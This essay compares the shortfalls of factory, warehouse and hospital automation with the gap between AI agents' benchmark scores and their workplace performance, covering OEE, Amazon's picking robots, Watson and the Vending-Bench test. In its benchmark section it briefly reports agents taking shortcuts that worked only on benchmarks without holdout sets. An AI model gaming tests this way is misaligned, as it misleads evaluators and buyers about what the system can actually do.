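# Why automation in factories, hospitals and warehouses so often fell short of its vendors' claims, and what this means for testing AI agents

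## What vendors promise and what is measured

Automation in factories, hospitals and warehouses has often delivered less than its promoters said it would. In the summer of 2017, Tesla told shareholders it was confident of building 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, on lines it called "highly dense and automated" (Tesla, 2017). *Why Tesla Model 3 Deliveries Missed the Mark* reports that the company built 793 in the last seven working days of the year (Korosec, 2018). Tesla reached about 5,000 a week in July 2018, according to Greentech Media's *After Q2 Production Ramp-Up, Tesla Edges Toward Long-Term Profitability*.

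A deployment gap is the difference between a system's promised or tested performance and its performance in use. Any figure for the gap needs a stated scale. Tesla's gap at the end of 2017 was more than four-fifths of the promised output when measured in cars per week, and about half a year when measured in time.

Buyers of AI agents, software that carries out long tasks with little supervision, now face the same uncertainty. Developers advertise agents with test scores, and buyers want to know how well those scores predict performance at work. Factories have compared automation vendors' promises with actual results for decades, so those promises and the factories' methods of measurement are a good place to start.

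### What sellers claim

Vendors' most exact claims are about speed. ABB's *IRB 920T/IRB 920* (2022), the data sheet for a small four-axis arm that assembles electronics, lists a cycle time of 0.31 seconds for a picking motion that carries a 1 kg load 25 mm vertically, 300 mm across and 25 mm vertically again. Only one of the five versions on the sheet reaches that time; the others take 0.34 to 0.41 seconds. A footnote gives the condition as "Given motion pattern with optimized setup". Epson, a rival maker, uses much the same motion for several of its arms, along a path it describes as "optimized for maximum speed". A data sheet from Larraioz for another arm of this type states that such robots cannot run continuously at full speed and acceleration.

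The makers disclose all of this. A buyer who converts 0.31 seconds into 11,600 picks an hour has misread the sheet. Epson's definition, for example, covers a motion and excludes the time spent gripping a part or waiting for the next one. But the mistake is easy to make, because ABB's front page links the figure to "more products to be produced per hour".

Vendors usually state accuracy as a percentage close to 100. Zebra's *Rebl warehouse automation*, a supplier's success story about Swedish picking robots, reports more than 99.7% accuracy at 800 to 1,000 picks an hour. At the top speed, 99.7% would mean three wrong picks an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is good depends on the previous method's error rate and the cost of a wrong parcel, which the percentage doesn't show.

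Claims about labour are even looser. In *Numina Group and KUKA Introduce Batchbot™ 2.0 at MODEX 2026*, Maloney (2026) announces that mobile robots at a medical supplier's warehouse cut labour requirements by 50–60%, with each operator picking more than 300 order lines an hour. The same announcement credits the system with "50% productivity gains", which would reduce the labour needed for the same work by only a third. The figures may refer to different parts of the operation. Maloney gives neither the earlier picking rate nor the period of measurement, so an outsider cannot check either figure.

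Payback time, the purchase price divided by the monthly saving, puts all of this in financial terms. There is little evidence on what sellers typically quote. Wisp's *Lumper Launches Autonomous Warehouse Robots*, a blog post from the selling side, cites industry guides that put payback for warehouse robots at 8 to 24 months. The post adds that this range assumes the installation goes to plan, the volumes hold and the building needs no reconfiguration.

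Speed depends mostly on the machine, and accuracy depends on both the machine and the goods it handles. Labour savings and payback time depend on the buyer's whole operation, so the vendor has the least control over whether those claims hold, even though buyers care about them most.

### How factories measure output in use

Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) is manufacturers' standard measure of the difference between what a machine could make and what it does make. It combines how much of the time the machine runs, how fast it runs, and how much of what it makes is good. *Overall Equipment Effectiveness* (Ng Corrales, Lambán and colleagues, 2020) traces the measure to a 1988 work by Seiichi Nakajima on factory maintenance and reports that engineers have since adapted it to mines, ports and road transport.

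OEE = availability × speed × quality

Availability is running time divided by scheduled time. Speed (the engineering literature calls it "performance") is the time the output would have taken at the ideal rate, divided by running time. Quality is good units divided by all units. Multiplying the three cancels out running time and total units, leaving good output as a share of what the machine would have made at the ideal rate over the whole scheduled time.

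A machine rated at 1,000 parts an hour should make 10,000 parts in a ten-hour shift. If breakdowns and adjustments stop it for an hour, the total falls to 9,000. If small jams and cautious settings also hold it to 90% of its rated speed while it runs, it makes 8,100. If one part in twenty is faulty, 7,695 good parts remain. That is 90% × 90% × 95%, or about 77% of rated output, although none of the three losses would worry a manager on its own.

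Nakajima's targets were 90%, 95% and 99%, which multiply to 85%, a level that industry came to call world class. Measured averages of overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) are well below it. *Misconceptions Within the Use of Overall Equipment Effectiveness* (Bengtsson, Andersson and Ekström) cites averages of 51.5% for 98 Swedish companies between 2006 and 2012, and 65% for more than 800 machines at 23 companies in 2013 and 2014. In the second group, food and drink makers averaged 74% and automated production of discrete parts averaged 59%. *Handling of production disturbances in the manufacturing industry* lists studies from 1993 onwards with results between 40% and 60%. *Identification of maintenance improvement potential using OEE assessment* (Ylipää, Skoogh and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 98 Swedish companies and found that losses of operational efficiency lowered the total more than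 losses of availability did, which suggests that breakdowns were not the main problem.

The ideal rate in the OEE formula is whatever rate the factory enters, which need not be the one in the catalogue, so these scores do not establish that machine makers overstate output by a factor of two. Some studies have reported speed factors above 100%, which means those factories entered a rate slower than their machines could run. Definitions of a loss also differ. Nakajima's original version leaves out planned downtime, missing material and missing staff, but some companies count them, so a low score may reflect the owner's scheduling more than the machine. OEE tests a seller's claim only if the buyer enters the seller's rated speed and records what caused each loss.

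The same OEE score can also result from very different performance. Bengtsson and colleagues compare two days on one machine. On the first, availability is 80%, speed 70% and quality 95%; on the second, 70%, 95% and 80%. Both come to 53%, but on the second day the machine spoils one part in five. They also report from their own years in industry that some people resist shortening a machine's cycle because a faster ideal rate lowers the score. OEE doesn't include money or the number of people at the machine, so a factory could raise its score by hiring three workers to clear jams on a machine it bought to save labour.

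Payback therefore has to be calculated separately, and the payback period can lengthen by a larger percentage than output falls. Suppose a robot costs $600,000, saves $60,000 a month in wages at full rated output and costs $10,000 a month to run. It pays for itself in 12 months. At 77% of rated output, if the saving falls in proportion, the net gain drops to $36,200 a month and payback takes nearly 17 months. At the Swedish average of 51.5%, it takes almost 29 months, well outside the range the industry guides quote.

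### Three kinds of shortfall

There are three quite different reasons why a factory might get less than it hoped from a robot arm with a rated cycle of 0.31 seconds.

The claim may have been false as stated, meaning that the arm needs 0.40 seconds even on the maker's own motion with the maker's own load. Anyone with the data sheet and a timer can show this, so false claims about physical specifications are probably uncommon. A claim like "50–60% less labour" is much harder to prove false, because the seller describes no test that a buyer could repeat. Wording can also make a claim almost impossible to disprove. For example, a single good day would make Numina's accuracy figure of "up to 99.98%" true.

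A claim may also have been true only under test conditions. The arm does complete the published test motion in 0.31 seconds, but the factory's part weighs 3 kg and has to travel twice as far, into a fixture that doesn't let the arm round the corners of its path. The buyer needed a trial on its own parts before paying, because repeating the maker's test would only have confirmed the published time.

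A vendor's claim can be true of the machine and still not bring the promised result. A robot arm may run at its advertised speed all day on the factory's own parts, but if the next station, at two seconds per part, was already limiting output, the factory ships no more than before, and a faster arm would not help.

Real cases mix these causes, and the people involved have reasons to prefer one diagnosis. A seller, for example, would rather hear that the buyer's conditions were unusual than that the specification was wrong. But the causes need very different remedies, so it is worth working out how much of a shortfall is due to each.

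### Agents, benchmarks and graders

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a code editor. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts and reports no consensus on a definition. Some accounts stress the use of tools, others stress the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others require continual learning. The paper suggests asking instead what a given system can do and how it fails, which is sensible advice for buyers too.

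A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. In a typical coding benchmark, the agent receives a software project and a description of a fault. It reads and edits the files, runs the program and submits a change. The grader is a program that runs automatic checks on the result. If 400 of 500 attempts pass, the score is 80%.

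That 80% is like the 0.31 seconds on ABB's data sheet. Both come from a standard exercise under conditions that the tester sets, and both are mainly useful for comparing products. The 80% also leaves out much of what the buyer will pay for. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that the field's narrow focus on accuracy had produced needlessly complex and costly agents. It also found that many benchmarks lacked an adequate holdout set, meaning tasks that developers never see while building, so agents took shortcuts that worked only on the benchmark. These shortcuts resemble Epson's path "optimized for maximum speed", except that Epson prints the condition next to the figure. Agents have improved a great deal since that analysis, but better agents don't resolve the criticism, which concerns how the tests are designed.

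The comparison with factories is imperfect, because factory work can be timed in seconds and "ability at software engineering" can't be measured that way. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks, unlike rulers or scales, measure abstract qualities indirectly and without a definite unit. Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence and personality. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits two of them, Cronbach and Meehl, with formalising construct validity, an idea that AI evaluators now borrow.

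Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other tasks, people or places. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts later performance in the setting that matters.

A benchmark that has "software engineering" in its title but contains only small repairs has weak construct validity. If its scores hold for public projects but not for a bank's thirty-year-old code, it has weak external validity. Predictive validity should matter most to a buyer, and it doesn't always accompany the other two. A set of puzzles that nobody needs solved might still rank agents in the same order as an office would after using them for six months. To find out, someone has to compare the two rankings after those six months.

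*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats agreement between graders, along with construct validity, as necessary for a valid score, since a score means little if two graders would judge the same attempt differently. But agreement is not enough, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss most of the work it is meant to cover.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The articles date from 2018 to 2024, before many of the benchmarks that developers now use for agents. Missing uncertainty estimates matter when scores are close. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so a rival that scores 76% may be just as good. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes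 that weak evidence of construct validity leaves many benchmarks "largely useless", which seems too strong. A score without a margin of error or a validity check may still be informative, but the buyer cannot tell how informative.

### How far the comparison goes

A production line stays much the same for years, because changing it means stopping it and buying new equipment. The model inside an AI agent may be replaced within months, and the agent's owner can give it a new kind of task by writing new instructions. A shortfall measured in an agent may therefore disappear with the next model, whereas in a factory it would have lasted a decade. A good result may not survive the replacement either, so even a careful workplace study can be out of date by the time it is published.

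Agents are also less repeatable than robot arms. ABB rates the 0.31-second arm to return to the same point within 0.02 mm, so one successful cycle is decent evidence that the next will succeed. An agent may take a different route each time it attempts a task, and Tabassi and colleagues note that a single accuracy score does not capture that variation. They also raise a problem that robot arms do not have, which is that the benchmark's tasks may have been in the model's training text. In that case, a high score partly reflects memory.

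Paying for robots can be more like paying for software than buying a production line. According to Wisp, Lumper charges per pick for its robots, so a warehouse can scale them up or down like temporary staff.

Workplace problems that made machines fall short, such as a slow approval step or an untidy stockroom, are the most likely to affect AI agents too, because they remain when the vendor ships a new model. Mechanical problems, such as a worn gripper, apply poorly to agents or not at all. The history of machines can therefore suggest where agents might fall short in deployment, but finding out by how much requires measuring agents at work.

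## How often automation falls short, and who does the counting

There is no trustworthy figure for how often automation falls short of its sellers' claims. Studies of factories roughly suggest that equipment seldom fails outright but often delivers only part of the benefit the buyer expected, and that firms that install robots still gain on average. People can cite good research to argue either that automation usually disappoints or that it usually benefits the buyer, because the researchers measured different things.

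### What the factory studies counted

During the 1980s manufacturers spent heavily on robots, computer-controlled machine tools and the software to link them, which researchers together called "advanced manufacturing technology". Voss (1988), in *Success and failure in advanced manufacturing technology*, argued that success with this equipment comes in two stages. Technical success means the equipment works, and business success means the company realises the full benefits. Voss found that technical success was not enough to bring about business success. Outright failure was rare, but companies often missed some of the benefits.

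"Rare" and "often" are too vague to give a rate, and full benefits are a demanding standard for business success. A company that got 80% of the benefits it hoped for missed that standard, as did one that got 10%. Turning a result like Voss's into a "failure rate" therefore counts many useful machines as failures.

Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School measured one kind of shortfall in *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), which compared 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. These systems are groups of machine tools under common computer control, sold on their ability to switch quickly between different parts. The American systems made an average of 10 different parts each, compared with 93 for the Japanese systems. The American machines worked, but their owners used little of the flexibility they had paid for. Jaikumar blamed management more than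 equipment, which is plausible given how well similar technology did in Japan.

Economists who study robots have mostly asked instead whether buyers ended up better off than they would have been without them. In *Robots at Work*, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that growing robot use added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5% to productivity over the period. Prices fell, as did low-skilled workers' share of employment, but total employment did not fall significantly. Because thriving industries might have bought more robots anyway, they also predicted each industry's robot use from the share of its work in 1980 that robots later became able to do.

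*Robots and Firms* (Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20–25% within four years, compared with similar firms that did not. They also employed about 10% more people, while labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The adopters were already larger and more productive before they bought robots. The comparison adjusts for that, but a weaker firm that bought the same robots might still gain less.

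These gains don't rule out widespread disappointment, because neither team of economists recorded what the sellers had promised. Suppose a supplier tells a firm that robots will raise its output by 40%, and output rises by 22%. That firm would be a typical success in the Spanish data, but its gain is 45% smaller than promised, and Voss would have classed it as a technical success that missed its full benefits. An average of 22% can also include firms that gained 50% and firms that gained nothing.

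### Why the well-known cases mislead

Most people's impression of automation comes from individual stories, which are almost never picked at random. Tesla's Model 3 line became famous because the company had publicly promised its shareholders a precise target and missed it by a wide margin. A bottling plant that installs a palletising robot on schedule doesn't make the news. Failures also attract more coverage than their repair, so far more people remember that Tesla missed its target than that it hit the target about six months later.

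Vendors' success stories have the opposite bias. A supplier such as Zebra chooses which customers to write about, and it has no reason to choose an unhappy one. It also chooses what to measure and over what period. The next buyer could learn almost nothing about its own chances from 50 such stories, even if all were accurate, because the supplier could have 50 happy customers out of 60 or out of 6,000.

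If Voss was right, most installations belong in neither collection. They work, they fall somewhat short, and no one writes them up.

### When the seller does the measuring

IBM's work with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is often cited as a failure of AI, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. In October 2013 the two organisations announced that the hospital would use Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in a campaign to end cancer. The Oncology Expert Advisor, the product they were developing, would draw on patients' records and the medical literature to suggest treatments, starting with leukaemia.

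Three years later the University of Texas System's auditors published a special review of the project. The hospital had spent $62.1 million on outside contractors, including $39.2 million on IBM, whose first contract had been for $2.4 million. The auditors criticised how the hospital had chosen, approved and paid those contractors. They also noted that the hospital had since changed its electronic record system and nobody had updated the Expert Advisor to work with the new one.

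The auditors were reviewing procurement and stated that their findings were not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. So the document people most often cite for Watson's failure in Houston does not show that Watson gave bad advice. The project team had checked the system's suggestions against the judgement of the hospital's own leukaemia specialists, but it never ran a trial comparing patients whose doctors used the system with patients whose doctors did not. Without such a trial, there was no evidence of better care to support the 2013 announcement, and little evidence for the later claim that Watson couldn't do medicine.

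Interested parties also produced or helped fund the early figures in other parts of medicine. Companies that sold electronic health records helped fund RAND's 2005 estimate of the savings from such records, and Epic validated its own sepsis alarm before outside hospitals did.

An honest seller can still publish unreliable figures, because it may not know how well its product works. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products and found that 63% had low confidence in whether a new model improved what they sold. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, and companies that worry about testing may have been more likely to respond, but 17 of the 27 were still releasing updates without being sure they helped.

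### "95% of generative AI pilots fail"

The best-known failure rate for AI comes from *The GenAI Divide*, an August 2025 report from the NANDA initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most people learned of it from Sheryl Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), a Fortune article whose headline said that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reread the report in 2026 and found that it does not support the headline. The figure concerns custom AI tools that a company builds or buys for a specific job. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots was 75%. Wiblin points out that the report's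 description of its own chart contains the same mistake.

The standard for success was also high. A tool had to show a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and the report defines neither word. Projects that broke even counted as failures, as did those on course to pay off in their second year. The figure also excluded general-purpose chatbots, although staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used generative AI for work.

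The corrected figure of 25% is also uncertain. Fortune described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report lists 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Wiblin infers that the 5% came from the interviews alone, which would mean two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The success rate among pilots would then be based on about ten companies, and three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

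All four people who wrote the report had links to NANDA, which develops ways for AI agents to work together, and the report recommends that kind of technology to fix the failures it describes. A seller can profit from a high failure rate among other sellers' products. Wiblin is not neutral either, since 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on the risks of powerful AI, but anyone with the report can check his arithmetic.

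Other industry figures have similar problems. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) cites IBM guidance that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole enterprise. The 25% figure resembles the corrected MIT figure, but it measures returns against expectations, so an initiative could make money and still fall in the other 75%. The same paper cites a prediction by Gartner, a research firm, that companies will cancel over 40% of projects involving AI agents. Some writers now cite this prediction as if the cancellations had happened.

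### The "37% gap"

Firstsource, a company that sells outsourced business services, says in *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* that AI agents show a 37% gap between laboratory benchmarks and real-world use. It calls this the central finding of the CLEAR framework, a proposal for scoring agents on cost, speed, accuracy, compliance and reliability.

The framework comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), which tested six agents on 300 office tasks. The paper mentions the 37% gap three times but doesn't measure it. None of the agents was deployed in a company, so there were no workplace results to compare with the test results. Mehta's source for the figure is research at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The reference list names the wrong authors for that research, though the title is right.

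The Amazon paper, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), also contains no data from production. Shu and colleagues tested whether a team of specialised agents under a supervising agent does better than one agent with all the tools. They wrote 30 scenarios each for travel planning, mortgages and software development. One language model played the customer, another simulated the responses of the booking systems and other tools, and a third judged whether the conversation had met a list of requirements.

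| Field | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

Shu and colleagues describe this as a drop of "up to 37%" when one agent replaces the team. The paper's only 37% figure is the largest of three differences between two software designs in the same simulated test, and it equals 11 scenarios out of 30. The abstract gives the same difference as an improvement of up to 70%, because 90% is 70% more than 53%.

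So the figure doesn't follow from either paper. Nobody in this chain of citations measured the gap between agents' benchmark scores and their performance at work, though it may well be large and could even be 37% for some agent. Firstsource also doesn't specify whether its 37% means percentage points or a share of the benchmark score. An agent that scores 80% on a benchmark would fall to 43% at work if it means percentage points, and to about 50% if it means a share of the score.

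Mehta's evidence for the framework needs similar care. The abstract reports that CLEAR scores predict "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, against 0.41 for accuracy alone (1 would be perfect). Success was measured by asking 15 people who manage AI deployments to rate, on a five-point scale, how ready the agents' work looked. Their ratings are useful, but they are forecasts of production success, and the study doesn't check whether they came true. Some of the paper's results also contradict each other. The main table gives the cheapest agent a success rate of 70.3%, behind a GPT-4 agent at 72.3%, but averaging the paper's results for the six kinds of task, weighted by the number of tasks, puts the cheapest agent ahead, at 73.4% to 70.5%.

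### Forecasts that were too low and promises that were too high

Both of those figures made AI look worse than the evidence warranted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that most people had also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

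Forecasters underestimated revenue as well as benchmark results. Professional-grade forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were about right that AI would not yet have large effects on national output or employment. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

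A different set of forecasts gives a different result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd drew largely on numerical forecasts from panels, while the ledger collects bold statements by famous people. Bold predictions attract attention, so a list of loud ones will contain many misses even when the typical forecaster is too cautious.

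An AI agent can also exceed forecasts while falling short of its vendor's claims. Suppose forecasters expect that by 2026 an agent will handle 30% of a firm's invoices without help, a vendor promises 80%, and the agent manages 50%. The forecasters were too pessimistic, yet the vendor's customer is disappointed. In practice, forecasters and buyers are usually concerned with different quantities, since forecasters mostly predict how the best model will do on a test and buyers care about how a product performs in a particular office.

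Those quantities can differ greatly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported from its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough, because the benchmark horizons are extrapolated from a general index of ability and the companies' internal tasks are a different mix. But the internal figures are easier to believe than most, because the companies reported them even though they make their own products look weaker.

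The ledger lists the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss. Many companies have since reached almost 100%, according to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, so the forecast was wrong mainly about the date. People had also expected that software output would then explode and engineers would become obsolete, but Narayanan reports that companies ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers, and that it remains unclear whether users are getting better software.

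## Tests run in tidier conditions than the work

An automated system can pass a fairly run test and still do worse at work, because the test contained easier cases. Engineers tune the system on the examples they have, which are mostly common ones, and then demonstrate it to buyers on similar ones. The workplace adds cases that nobody thought to collect. The system fails more often on these, and each failure tends to take a person longer to sort out because the problem is unfamiliar.

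Suppose a picking robot succeeds with 98% of common items and 60% of unusual ones. A worker needs one minute to put right a failure on a common item and five minutes for an unusual one. For every 1,000 items, the results depend on the mix:

| Share of unusual items | Success rate | Failures | Staff time on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 5% | 96.1% | 39 | 119 minutes |
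| 20% | 90.4% | 96 | 416 minutes |
| 40% | 82.8% | 172 | 812 minutes |

The robot is equally capable in every row. With 5% unusual items, its success rate drops by only two points, but staff spend six times as long on failures, and unusual items already cause more than half of them. A seller who publishes only the overall success rate gives the buyer one row of the table. With separate rates for ordinary and unusual items, a buyer could count the unusual items in its own orders and work out its own row.

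### Robots that pick and stow

In 2015, 26 teams, mostly from universities, entered the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest for robots that take products off a warehouse shelf. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers simplified the job. The teams knew all 25 products in advance, and each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 of them from the middle of the shelf. About half the teams still scored zero. The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items, a rate of 30 an hour, compared with about 400 an hour for a person.

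Some of the trouble came from differences a person would barely notice. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which dramatically affected the robots' vision, and the crayons came in two box designs. The organisers let each team choose which version to use, but Correll and colleagues point out that an industrial system would have to handle both.

Later contests were harder, and the robots improved. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports a speed of about 100 items an hour for the winning robot. In 2017 the organisers revealed half of the items only 45 minutes before each run. The winning method succeeded on 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt, according to *Vulcan Pick*, a paper by Park, Kulick and colleagues from Amazon's robotics division.

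Amazon's Vulcan is a pair of robotic systems that work on the company's fabric shelves, where elastic bands hold a jumble of products in each compartment. One stows new stock and the other picks items for orders. When Amazon introduced Vulcan in May 2025, it said the robots could handle about 75% of the types of item it stores, at speeds comparable to its employees'.

That claim is well supported for stowing. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, against 243 for people on the same floor. The robots were 8% slower than the workers and 25% below their design target of 300 an hour. The same software had reached 308 an hour in an experiment at a single station. The experiment may have left out stoppages that the monthly average included, but a buyer who saw only the experiment would still have expected over a third more items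 an hour than the robots stowed that month.

The robots also had help from a worker, who checked every item before it entered the system and held back liquids and damaged goods, among other things. Even then, results depended heavily on how full the shelf was. Across 100,000 attempts, the robots succeeded 90.7% of the time when they could slide an item into free space, but only 66.7% of the time when they first had to push other products aside. About a fifth of attempts needed pushing, so the overall rate was 85.9%. On fuller shelves, where half the attempts might need pushing, the same two rates would give an overall rate of 79%.

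Most of the failures were minor. In 9.3% of attempts the robot kept hold of the item and could try again later. In another 3.8% something fell on the floor, and in 0.24% the robot damaged a product. Hudson and colleagues warn that damage is so costly that the system is commercially viable only if damage is very rare. Workers at Amazon stow items more than 14 billion times a year, and at that volume a 0.24% damage rate would mean about 34 million incidents a year.

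Picking is harder, because the robot has to find a particular product and pull it out sideways without dragging out the items next to it. Software first examined photographs of the shelves and sent the robot only the requests it judged suitable. Of the 6,561 requests that reached the robot between January and March 2025, it attempted to extract 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690. Park and colleagues report a success rate of 91%, which is the share of attempts that succeeded, but the robot fulfilled only 71.5% of the requests sent to it. Most of the difference came from cases in which the robot could not find the item or a safe way to grip it.

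Without the screening software, the robot failed to find a workable plan for more than 60% of requests. Screening cut that to under 20%. Much of the robot's success therefore came from being given requests it could handle. When the software misjudges a request, a mobile robot must still carry the whole shelf to a human picker, which can add to congestion on the warehouse floor.

The claim about speed has much less support for picking. The system ran for about six hours each weekday over six months and handled a little over 12,000 requests, or roughly 16 an hour. The rate may be low because the warehouse sent it few requests, and the early months were spent largely on connecting it to other software, but the rate is no evidence that the system picks at human speed.

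Amazon's most successful robot arm, Robin, has an easier job because it lifts packages off a conveyor belt after someone has put the awkward products into boxes and bags. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 Robin arms were handling up to 6 million packages a day and had moved more than 2 billion in total. A production trial, with about 1.16 million picks for each method, compared the best hand-written rules for choosing a package with a model trained on Robin's past picks. The rules succeeded 92.3% of the time and the model 93.7%, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (具身志, 2026), an article from a Chinese robotics outlet. Amazon tested both methods on live packages, so it didn't have to infer warehouse performance from laboratory results.

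Fortune (2025) reported in November that Vulcan was working in only a couple of facilities. By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but most moved shelves and carts, and only a few thousand were arms that handle products or packages. 具身志 reports that Amazon expected wider use of Vulcan in 2027, which fits the "next couple of years" it had announced at the launch. Amazon unveiled another robot, the multi-armed Blue Jay, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). The update gives no reason but says the underlying technology will remain in use.

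### Humanoid robots in factories

Makers of humanoid robots promise a machine that can take over many jobs in a building designed for people, but the published factory results cover only a few jobs, with the same parts arriving all day. Figure, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for 30,000 cars at BMW's plant in South Carolina, over about 1,250 hours. With a cycle time of 84 seconds and one cycle per car, the job would take 700 hours, so the robots were not loading parts for over 40% of their running time. They may have been waiting for the line. The totals show that a humanoid can do one repetitive job for months, but not how it compares with a worker at the same station.

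UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. It was aiming for 80% by 2027. The estimate of current productivity is unusually unflattering for a seller's own figure, but UBTech didn't publish the measurements behind it. Humanoids may well have become faster since.

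### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Google developed a system that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye, and it matched specialists in tests. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described what happened when nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand began to use it.

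During the first six months, the nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% of them as too poor to grade. Good retinal photographs need a dark room so that the patient's pupils open wide, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Many of the rejected images were blurred or had dark patches. The rejections frustrated nurses, who could sometimes see that part of the eye looked healthy.

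Google had set the system to refuse doubtful images so that it would avoid wrong diagnoses. The clinic then had to send those patients to a specialist elsewhere, often on another day. The internet connection caused further delays. At one clinic it failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

In a larger study published in 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the system's diagnoses were very good, although people often cite the earlier study as proof that it failed in practice. Their study covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. For disease that threatened sight, the system was right in 94.7% of cases, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, a difference that could be due to chance. The system caught 91.4% of the patients with such disease, while the specialists caught 84.8%.

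The second study's fieldwork overlapped with Beede's, so it was not testing a repaired product. Both results can be true of the same system, because accuracy measures how often a diagnosis is right and the rejection rate measures how often a clinic fails to get one. A test on photographs from well-equipped hospitals could have predicted the accuracy quite well but would have missed most of the rejections. The remedies included darker rooms, better photographs and a specialist to look at the rejected images, none of which required a more accurate model.

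### An AI shopkeeper in simulation and in an office

Tests of AI agents have the same problem when they replace people with a simulation. In February 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, published Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email and sets prices, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. A formula sets how much customers buy, based on factors such as price, weather and day of the week.

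The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one human who tried the test finished with $844. The averages don't show that every model had some very bad runs, in which it lost track of deliveries or got stuck in strange loops. Still, a reader of the scores could reasonably have expected a newer Claude model to run a small shop at a profit.

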